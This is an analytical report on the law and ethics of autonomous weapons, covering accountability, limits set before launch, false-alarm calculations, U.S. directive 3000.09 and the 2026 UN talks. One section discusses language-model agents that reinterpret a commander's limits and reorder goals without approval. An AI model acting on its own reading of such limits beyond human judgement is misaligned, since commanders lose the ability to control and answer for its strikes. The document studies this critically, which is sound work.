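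The argument from dignity would also still apply if the technology improved. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, held that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. Other critics say such a weapon reduces its victim to a data point. Davison connects this concern to the Martens Clause, under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" still protect people where no treaty covers the case.

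Heller replies that people decided which kinds of target an autonomous weapon would attack, and they can feel the weight of that decision. The weapon itself does not decide anything in the way a person does. Older methods do not treat victims more personally either. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't know whom it is killing, and soldiers who lay down barrage fire aim at an area, not a particular person. In "signature strikes", American drone crews attacked groups of men because their behaviour resembled that of terrorists, without knowing who they were. The victim of a missile usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

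These comparisons show that the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons, but it may still be a real one. Someone who takes dignity seriously could conclude that signature strikes, which were very controversial, were wrong as well.

The case of the man with the rifle also differs from a bombing raid because he has noticed the drone and is responding to it. A pilot who is watching can see his raised hands and accept his surrender, but if nobody is watching, he must rely on a programmer having anticipated the gesture. Accuracy tests cannot settle whether this difference matters morally when the software spares him just as reliably. Heller admits that the argument from dignity cannot be refuted, only accepted or rejected along with its premises.

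Few people, however, would protect dignity no matter how many civilians died as a result. Sparrow, one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, accepts that the case for them would be strong if they killed fewer civilians than human troops do. Other philosophers suggest that a fall from 10,000 civilian deaths to 1,000 might well outweigh the wrong of letting a machine kill. The disagreement is then about how many lives the weapons would have to save, and it remains hypothetical until someone demonstrates that they save lives.

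A person can also show mercy to an enemy whom the law allows him to kill. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten to take cover. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the German would now give away the position of their trenches. Heller shares some of the sergeant's doubts, since a man whom soldiers spare may later kill someone. He also argues that such mercy is rare and that the law doesn't require it. Both points are correct, but a pilot who sees a terrified man drop his rifle and run can choose to spare him, much as the soldiers at Anzio did, and nobody can make that choice when an autonomous drone attacks.

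### Who answers for a wrongful death

Suppose the man surrenders and the drone, operating without a pilot, kills him anyway. Critics fear that no person could fairly be punished in the drone's place, because the commander did not choose this target, the operator only switched the weapon on, and the programmer never knew the man existed.

The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible for the weapons they choose to use, and in some cases this is plainly right. A commander who sends a drone to kill everyone in a village cannot use the drone's autonomy as a defence. If he knows that its software attacked two surrendering men last week and launches it again unchanged, he can hardly claim that he did not expect another such attack. Heller adds that orders and programming usually leave traces in the machine, which may make an investigation easier. Investigators can read those traces only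 if the army keeps them and hands them over.

In a third case, the software has passed its tests and worked well for months, then misreads a dropped rifle in a way nobody foresaw. No one is guilty of a war crime, because these crimes require intent, knowledge or, under some rules, recklessness. Heller accepts that this is a gap in accountability but points out that the same gap exists for people. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime either, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. Heller thinks the important question is whether machines would make such errors more often than soldiers do, and answering it again requires the missing comparison.

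The two cases he compares do differ in one way. The soldier looked at the ambulance and made a judgement, so his superiors can ask what he saw and retrain or discipline him even if no court can convict him. With the drone, there may be nobody who looked. An engineer can correct the software, perhaps more reliably than an officer can correct a soldier, but that doesn't hold anyone accountable for the death.

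The large number of people behind a weapon can also make it unclear who is responsible for an attack. This already happens without autonomous weapons, as with the outdated intelligence in the Minab case. Heller argues that having many people involved can even make it easier to hold someone responsible, because only one of them needs to have known what could go wrong. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know this could happen, but a programmer did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This example is doubtful because, if the officer committed no crime, it is unclear whose crime the programmer aided.

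He is more convincing about commanders. They can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under their control, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors do not have to name the culprit if they can show that the culprit belonged to a unit under the commander's control. An army therefore cannot escape responsibility just because it is unclear which of its operators misused a weapon. But the rule applies only when a person has committed a crime, so it does not cover an unforeseen error.

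So whether it is fair to blame a commander for the man's death depends heavily on what the army told him before the launch. If he knew how often the software fails to recognise surrender and still sent the drone to a village where soldiers were likely to give up, he risked other people's lives and can be asked to justify it. If the army never measured the error rate, or kept it from him, his superiors are more to blame than he is.

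## Limits set in advance when no one can intervene

If nobody can call a weapon back after launch, commanders have to make every judgement about the attack beforehand. They don't yet know what the weapon will find, so they can't judge the particular target or the people near it. They can only decide what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, and under what conditions it must stop.

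Israel's Harpy operates within limits set in advance. The crew sends it to an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it receives a radar signal that matches one of its stored descriptions, then dives into the transmitter.

Radars suit this method well. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, points out that some frequencies generally do not occur in nature or among civilian objects. But a matching signal gives no information about the radar's surroundings, since a military radar on a lorry sends the same signal from a hilltop as from a hospital car park. The crew can deal with this only through the other limits, by choosing an area without hospitals and ending the search before the lorry could reach one.

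### Judging targets nobody has seen

In the American view, a person can exercise sufficient judgement by setting such limits. The 2018 paper separates judgement from control. An operator who approves each strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises "little, if any, judgment". A commander can exercise judgement without controlling each strike by thinking hard about where to send a weapon and then leaving it alone, for example after confining it to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a military objective, so artillery may fire at it too.

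The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) extends this to targets that the commander "did not know of" when he activated the weapon. Examples are a defence against incoming rockets and a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass, laid in the expectation of tanks but with no particular tank in mind. On this account, the commander respects distinction if he means to hit only military objectives and the weapon is reliable enough to do that. For proportionality, he compares the risk to civilians from activating the weapon with the expected military gain. His precautions might include warnings, monitoring and a self-destruct mechanism.

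Mines are an awkward precedent, though. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A mine stays where someone put it, but it may outlast the war. States first tried to protect civilians with fences, monitoring and time limits, but in 1997 most decided to ban anti-personnel mines.

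The United States replies that a new weapon that attacks only enemy forces entering the pass could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire. It adds that, if so, the law might favour using the weapon as a precaution. The comparison is fair, but the paper gives no test results for such a weapon.

The ICRC also accepts that people can make the legal judgement in advance, but it asks much more of them. Whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. No one could do that for a whole city over a week, so the ICRC wants strict limits on area, duration and the number of strikes. It would rule out attacks on people and allow only targets that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. A person should be able to supervise the weapon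 and switch it off. If that is impossible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The two also disagree about when an attack begins. The United States thinks that activating a weapon might not be an attack, which makes sense for a rocket defence that stands idle for weeks. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins at activation, because people can make no legal assessment after that. The ICRC's reading is better for a weapon that nobody can reach. Otherwise the attacker's duties would begin only when the sensor found a match, and by then no person could carry them out.

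*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) tells commanders to consider some of the same things as the ICRC, including which civilians will be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it selects targets, and how many military targets the area contains. But the United States treats these as factors to weigh, whereas the ICRC wants fixed conditions.

### The same drone over a larger area

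A rough calculation combines several of these factors:

expected false alarms = area searched × civilian vehicles per square kilometre × false-alarm rate.

Suppose a drone searches for four tanks using recognition software that finds 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks.

| Search | Civilian vehicles per square km | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Share of matches that are wrong |
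|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 square km of farmland | 5 | 0.2 | 18 percent | 5 percent |
| 100 square km of farmland | 5 | 5 | 99 percent | 57 percent |
| 100 square km of almost empty steppe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 4 square km of a town | 200 | 8 | Over 99 percent | 68 percent |

The drone is the same in every row. If it attacks the first match it finds, it has about a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in the small search of farmland, but in the large search it is more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a tank. Even a small area gives little protection in a town, and a large one may be fairly safe where hardly anyone lives, so a limit on area is of little use without a count of the civilians inside it.

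The number of drones also limits how many mistaken attacks are possible, because a drone with one warhead can make only one, however many false alarms its software raises. Ten such drones over the 100 square kilometres of farmland could attack all five wrongly identified vehicles.

The large search of farmland is clearly unlawful by the ICRC's standard, under which an attack is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The small search is a harder case. A commander who weighs risks as the United States proposes might accept 0.2 expected false alarms for the chance to destroy a tank, but one who has to answer for every possible strike probably could not. If that test were taken literally, no weapon would pass it, because any weapon can go astray. The ICRC's standard therefore depends on which errors count as reasonably foreseeable,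 and those surely include any error that the army has measured in its own tests.

The formula leaves out civilians standing next to a real tank. It also depends on the 1 percent figure still holding on the day, but snow or an unfamiliar type of lorry could raise it.

### How the judgement ages

A longer search also covers more vehicles. The 4 square kilometres of farmland contain 20 civilian vehicles at the start. If a road brings in another 60 an hour, a ten-minute search covers 30 vehicles and the expected number of false alarms rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A three-hour search covers 200 vehicles, with 2 expected false alarms.

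People can also enter the area on foot. If it is a square two kilometres across, someone can walk from the edge to the centre in 12 minutes. A commander who saw the tanks standing alone in a reconnaissance picture knows very little about who is beside them an hour later.

The reason for the attack can also disappear. The United States gives the example of a ceasefire negotiated after a commander has authorised a strike. For such cases, Pentagon policy at the time required designers to make weapons that would finish an attack within the time the commander intended or, if they could not, would stop or request instructions from an operator. A weapon without a radio link cannot contact an operator, so it has to stop if it cannot finish in time.

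A time limit is one of the easier limits to enforce, because a timer needs neither a radio nor a camera. A geographic boundary is harder, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may miscalculate its position and leave the permitted area.

### When the radio link fails

Autonomy is most useful when jamming cuts the link to the operator, but the operator can then no longer supervise the weapon. Designers and commanders therefore have to decide before launch what the weapon will do if the link is lost.

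| After the link fails | What the army gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon returns, lands or destroys itself | It makes no attack that nobody can stop | The enemy can protect its forces with a jammer |
| It attacks only a target that the operator has already approved | Jamming no longer saves that target | Civilians may have arrived since the approval, or the software may find the wrong vehicle |
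| It continues to search | It can hit targets that nobody had found | Any false alarm in the area can become an attack |

The best military argument for letting a weapon keep searching when it is jammed is that a weapon that always stops is easy to defend against. Letting it finish an attack on a target an operator has already approved meets much of this objection, because the enemy can't save a tank by jamming once the operator has chosen it. The army loses only the chance to attack targets it had not yet found. On land, that loss is usually acceptable, because nobody has looked at the surroundings of those targets.

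Continuing the search also makes jamming more dangerous for the people it is meant to protect, as may already have happened in Kyiv.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for military readers, takes a stricter view than the United States, arguing that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. That would rule out continuing the search without a link, whatever limits the commander had set. According to the ICRC, the duty of precaution may also rule this out in some cases, by requiring the attacker to use another weapon if a feasible one would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm. In Ukraine, that weapon might be a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, where the cable is long enough.

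An army that expects heavy jamming should judge a supervised weapon by what it will do without its operator, and test it under those conditions. The United States warns that a weapon developed to hit a specific target may cause unanticipated problems if soldiers use it against unknown ones. Ukraine's September test would not be enough, because pilots marked the targets.

### A radar at sea and fighters in a town

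Continuing the search is easiest to defend at sea. Suppose a weapon spends 30 minutes searching open water for the radar of a particular class of enemy warship. The ship will still be a military target at the end of the search. The commander can check which merchant ships are nearby and send a notice to mariners, which the United States lists as a precaution. Some risk remains, for example if a merchant ship sails close to the warship, but the commander can estimate it.

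The ICRC contrasts submarines with trucks. The sound, shape and course of a military submarine make it hard to confuse with a merchant ship. But a weapon that searches for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Even a truck that the software identifies correctly is a military target only while the soldiers are using it.

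The same limits protect people much less when the targets are fighters in a town. A description such as "armed man" also fits a guard, and a fighter may wear ordinary clothes. A boundary around the town still leaves the weapon among civilians. Even a ten-minute search leaves time for a fighter to drop his rifle and surrender. States also disagree on what a white flag means. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

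Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thinks limits can work even for weapons that target people. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argues that the problem of telling fighters from civilians almost disappears if commanders use such weapons only where they expect no civilians and have done everything feasible to keep civilians out. A front line that civilians have deserted meets this condition, but few towns do. Nasu acknowledges that such a front line can still contain wounded or surrendering soldiers, and warns that knowingly using a weapon that cannot spare them may amount to an order to leave no survivors, which the law forbids.

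### What the UN panel established about Libya

Nasu was writing about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that became famous because of a United Nations report. The drone can fly manually or autonomously, according to KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, described an offensive that Libya's government launched with Turkish support in March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator.

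The panel held Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo. But its account of the fighting lists the weapons with "or" between them, so it does not establish which ones carried out any particular strike. The drone's ability to attack without a link to its operator does not show that a crew used it that way, and the account does not attribute any deaths to it.

A later sentence about "significant casualties" has caused some confusion. Grammatically, it refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, not his soldiers. A press article reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook applied it to his forces, but also noted that the panel had not explicitly said the drones killed anyone. The manufacturer's denial, reported in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, is also inconclusive because the company had an obvious interest in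 making it.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya provides good evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but weak evidence that the weapon's software targeted anyone who died there. Its account of the fighting also leaves out the limits that the crews set on area, time and targets. The Lieber Institute argues that the debate over whether this was the first killing by an autonomous robot distracts from whether the crews used the weapon lawfully.

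The Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is much better documented. The operators limited the area by sending the drones towards one petrol station, but this did not make up for the lack of other limits. The likely targets were not military by nature, civilians were nearby, and nobody could call the drones off. The Swedish test in January, which had a standby pilot, was closer to what the ICRC recommends.

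### When software interprets the limits

Limits set in advance work only if the weapon applies them as the commander understood them. This is less certain with AI agents. In these systems, a large language model plans the steps towards a goal, carries them out using sensors and other software, and changes the plan as it goes. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that such agents move initiative and interpretation from people to software.

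In one of her examples, a commander orders an agent to maain air superiority over a sector. The agent breaks this into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for approval. In another, the agent has a record that tree shade once changed an enemy vehicle's apparent colour, so it proceeds at a lower level of confidence. If that raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent, the expected number of false alarms in the 4-square-kilometre search would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, although nobody had changed a limit.

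Davidovic thinks human judgement has to be at least part of the explanation of why a weapon struck one target and not another. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the charge better than the prosecutor's signature does. In the same way, if an agent selects and combines the information, a person's final approval explains little about the strike. She also considers the objection that people exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. She replies that judgement too far removed from the outcome no longer provides safety or makes anyone responsible.

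The comparison with the prosecutor does not fully support her argument, because the police officer is human. Commanders have always depended on human subordinates who decide what to show them and how to interpret an order. An agent is different because nobody can hold it responsible, and because its accumulated memory may lead it to treat two situations differently when they look the same to an observer.

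The strength of her argument also depends on the kind of limit. It is weaker for a boundary, a timer or a maximum number of strikes, because ordinary code outside the agent can enforce these. Davidovic herself recommends building in parts that no language model interprets. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for 30 minutes has decided most of what it can do, however capable its software is. Her argument is much stronger for limits such as "attack vehicles supporting the assault" or "stop if civilians are present", because the agent has to interpret the commander's words and so determines, for example, which vehicles they cover.

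An agent's ability to interpret instructions can also help. It might be able to apply one such as "stop if the defenders have left the village", whereas a Harpy can only match signals. But the army would have to test how the agent applies the instruction in many different villages, and the agent's memory could later change its behaviour, making the results out of date. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do.

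So far this is mostly a warning about the near future. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone, and she is concerned mainly with software that combines intelligence for commanders, less with drones that search alone. She finds no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril command software she uses as an example, relies on a language-model agent. But she quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which plans to use agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

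The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, suggests a useful check when officers have 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation: their legal adviser should ask whether what they have verified independently of the AI is enough to show that the target is lawful. Once a searching weapon is beyond radio range, nobody can ask this about the target it finds. The commander can rely only on limits that need no interpretation, such as the boundary, the timer and the number of warheads.

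## What governments require of human judgement

A commander who sends a weapon beyond radio range relies on limits that other people designed and tested. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most weapons of this kind before formal development and again before troops receive them for operational use. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Human Rights Watch thinks the policy is far too weak, but says that no country had published such a detailed one before.

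### Which weapons need approval

Three officials must agree at each of the two reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the review before fielding.

A weapon that can choose its own targets in one mode needs both approvals, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Commanders need the same approval to modify an exempt weapon or to use it in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

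The directive exempts four kinds of use:

| Exempt use | Illustrative example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | A drone that finishes its dive onto a tank the pilot marked | It has no mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself |
| Local defence of bases and of crewed ships or vehicles | Phalanx on a warship | An operator supervises it, the targets are objects, and the attack is too sudden or too large for slower methods |
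| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations | A gun that protects a robot boat | An operator supervises it, and the targets are objects |
| Force that is neither lethal nor physical | A jammer that picks which drones to disrupt | The targets are objects |

These weapons are exempt only from the two senior reviews. The armed services still have to test them, train their operators and have lawyers check that the weapons are legal.

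The exemption for local defence depends on the target and the purpose, not the surroundings. A gun that protects a base from drones can qualify whether the base is in a desert or in the middle of a town. Patriot would probably have qualified in 2003 too, since its crews were supervising a defence against ballistic missiles. The exemption makes sense for weapons that have been in use for decades, but their record includes fatal mistakes.

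The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably excludes decision-support software such as Maven. If so, it requires officials to review a drone that picks out one tank, but not software that helps a headquarters prepare a thousand targets in a day.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews at the request of any of the four reviewing officials.

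### What the tests must show

Before development, the officials mainly check that the design lets people exercise judgement, accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended. They also check that there is a plan for testing and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding an autonomous weapon, governments require tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

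The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, with a higher standard where a mistaken attack could do more harm. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to be set in later work, overseen by the under secretary for research. It also states that reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is of no use, but it leaves wide discretion over how much risk to accept.

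In the earlier three-hour search of farmland, the drone passed 200 civilian vehicles. To keep the expected number of false alarms to 0.1, its software could wrongly flag no more than one vehicle in 2,000. Testers would have to run the software on about 6,000 independent civilian vehicles without a false alarm to show this with 95 percent confidence. An official could read "sufficient confidence" as requiring a test of that size, or one with only a few hundred vehicles.

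After the first operational tests, developers have to check that later changes have not weakened the weapon's safety features, but the senior officials review the weapon again only if a change is substantial. A recognition model that developers retrain every few weeks, as Ukrainian firms often do, could become very different from the version the officials approved, even if no single update was large enough to trigger a new review.

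### Why nobody has to approve each attack

The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" can't mean that a person must approve every attack, because the directive also includes a process for approving autonomous weapons. Reviewers look for judgement in the planning and use of the weapon as a whole, and people can exercise that judgement by setting limits in advance.

American diplomats have said they left the phrase vague on purpose. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, they argued that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon's environment, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. Phalanx is the best argument for this view because it often leaves no time for a person's approval.

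Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what level of human judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also objects that the 2023 revision deleted several references to "control", which it says covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A Pentagon official replied at a briefing for campaigners that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgement. He said that removing it was "cleaner" and kept the focus on the continuing requirement for judgement.

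The reply explains why the Pentagon dropped one vague word but not what the remaining one means. A flexible standard could still be demanding if the department published examples of what it had accepted and refused. But in 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, the official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews are strict.

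The new definition of "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The organisation's fear that it would count only attacks on the wrong target and ignore other harm to civilians is therefore a weaker complaint.

Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch makes the same observation as a criticism. The directive allows even a weapon that seeks out and attacks people, provided that the officials approve it.

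### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine anticipates AI that acts while people monitor it. According to Bloomberg News, the doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide any. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

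The official who assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This need not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the official described a practice, not a rule, and did not say which decisions are critical. Phalanx in its automatic mode already selects and shoots at missiles, so the statement is true of Phalanx only if its software does not count as AI or if the critical decision is the one to switch it on.

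The June presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean newspaper article based on Washington Post reporting, said in late September that the new version was still not public, and it appears not to have been published since. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the update, as it did not publish the April doctrine either.

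The required contents of the new version are only partly known. AP reports that it must ensure the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon must then review it every year. The 2023 version could have stayed in force for ten years. More frequent reviews could help the policy keep up with the technology, but they also make the policy easier to loosen.

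An attack can respect the chain of command without a human judging that particular attack, as when a drone kills people in an area its commander chose. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and human input. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but only if people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That condition concerns reliability, so a weapon could meet it without anyone approving its attacks.

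On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said war is changing "faster than the process to support it" (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

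The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly. This doesn't change the directive's requirements, but the same few officials will probably have to review more weapons. If they can't keep up, the department can hire more staff to prepare the reviews or use the waiver more often. People outside the department might not know which it had chosen.

### The dispute with Anthropic

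Both Pentagon policy and suppliers' contracts can limit the use of autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supplied tools for the Pentagon's classified networks. It wanted assurances in its contract that the military would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

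Hegseth insisted that Anthropic allow any use of its AI that the Pentagon considered lawful. A Pentagon order requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. President Trump then tried to bar every federal agency from using Claude. Hegseth, for his part, wanted Anthropic declared a supply chain risk, a label intended as protection against foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued. AP's June account does not report the outcome of the lawsuit.

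Both sides have a serious case. Commanders have to know that software will work when they need it, and a private company is not accountable to anyone voters elected. But a company knows its product's weaknesses better than most customers do, and "lawful" is a loose limit because no treaty or American policy forbids autonomous weapons as such. The June memorandum favours the government by requiring future contracts to stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

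### The experts' text of September 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. On 5 September, a group of government experts finished three years of work by agreeing on a non-binding set of "elements" for a future instrument.

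According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text negotiated at the talks affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It also restricts weapons that cannot comply. But the negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics, and replaced references to international law in general with references to international humanitarian law alone.

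Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats, each side with around ten lawyers, reworked the text for about 15 hours at the end of the talks, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. According to the same reporting, relayed by Segye Ilbo, they also cut a provision requiring a person to review AI-selected targets before an attack. No other provision in the text would have come as close to requiring checks on target lists like Maven's.

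Human control therefore remained as a principle, but without most of the details that would have made it easier to apply. Even the principle can be read narrowly. In a United Nations transcript of the meeting, Türkiye states for the record that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase.

The Washington Post noted that some of the deleted provisions resemble existing American policy. The directive requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and the Pentagon's AI principles include reliability and traceability. The United States evidently objects less to these requirements than to accepting them internationally, where it could not waive or rewrite them alone.

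The negotiators also changed their description of the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used the provisionally agreed wording, a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. The September text refers instead to a combination of components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this could cover much more. In a network, a sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and the nearest weapon may attack it, so the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sensors and analysis software might then need the legal review that states carry out for new weapons. The chair of the talks said the new wording meant the same as the old.

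If Sari is right, the text covers more than the American directive, because it could treat software that no one would call a weapon as part of one. It would still not cover hurried approvals by a person.

### A mandate that leaves the main question open

In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a United Nations General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. Fewer states supported binding rules in Geneva. By September, 76 states had called for treaty negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, or 55 percent. In November, around 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so this support was not enough.

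The convention's Review Conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The members agreed instead that experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. That is true, although the same states can still block one in 2028.

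The United States prefers national guidelines and wanted flexibility on human judgement even in a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. As in its own directive, it reasons that the right level of judgement varies and that autonomy may make attacks more accurate. The April doctrine adds that adversaries may force it to turn to autonomous weapons. That is a good reason not to give up a useful weapon unilaterally, but a weaker argument against a treaty that would also bind the adversaries, unless one expects them to cheat.

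Russia also prefers national rules, according to Reuters, which gives no reason. Russia has an obvious interest in avoiding new limits, since it has probably already fielded an autonomous weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty on autonomous weapons because their effects are hard to predict. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to adopt its proposed limits on targets in the treaty, including a ban on using the weapons to attack people. Human Rights Watch and its partners argue that states have to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice, and they blame the consensus rule for years of delay. They wanted the negotiations to take one year.

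Campaigners propose meaningful human control as the standard. Human Rights Watch describes a treaty that would ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons to ensure that people keep control of them. Just Security considers the term as ambiguous as the American one. The criticism is reasonable, since neither phrase specifies how long a person must look at a target or how large an area a weapon may search.

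The American standard might accept a drone that nobody can recall, if its commander chose the area carefully, but a treaty built on meaningful human control would probably accept it only within tight limits, if at all. A treaty would also stop the army that wants to use the weapon from deciding for itself how much human control is enough.

### The rules applied to three weapons

| Weapon | American directive of 2023 | Experts' text of September 2026 | Red Cross and campaigners |
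|---|---|---|---|
| A drone locked on by its pilot | No senior review, if it has no mode for choosing targets itself | Probably outside the description, because a person selected the target | Outside the proposed bans |
| An automatic ship defence | No senior review, if an operator supervises it and the targets are objects | May or may not fit the description | Acceptable with limits and supervision |
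| A drone that hunts people | Permitted after two senior reviews, or with a waiver | Restricted if it cannot comply with the law of war | Banned |

All three approaches would allow the first drone, but what it does after the link fails is harder to assess. If it can then search for a new target, it has an autonomous mode, and the directive requires both reviews even if crews promise never to use that mode. The UN text could cover the drone too, because it depends on what a weapon is "capable of".

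There is also little disagreement about the ship defence. Human Rights Watch concedes that the American exemption for such weapons may be legitimate. The UN description is harder to apply because it covers weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and a gun meant for missiles can usually also hit a crewed aircraft.

Under the directive, American officials would ask whether the third weapon, the drone, accounts for the risk to people who are not targets and whether its users can exercise appropriate judgement. They might refuse it for a town and approve it for a stretch of front that civilians have left. The Red Cross and the campaigners would ban it in both places. A ban would rule out some attacks that might be lawful, such as those on fighters in a trench line with no civilians nearby. But it would not depend on officials to judge correctly, in secret, how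 well software recognises a wounded man or a surrender.

A ban would also be hard to verify. The first and third drones may have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. Inspectors would learn very little from counting drones and would need access to the software and to records of how crews had used it, which armies at war are unlikely to hand over.
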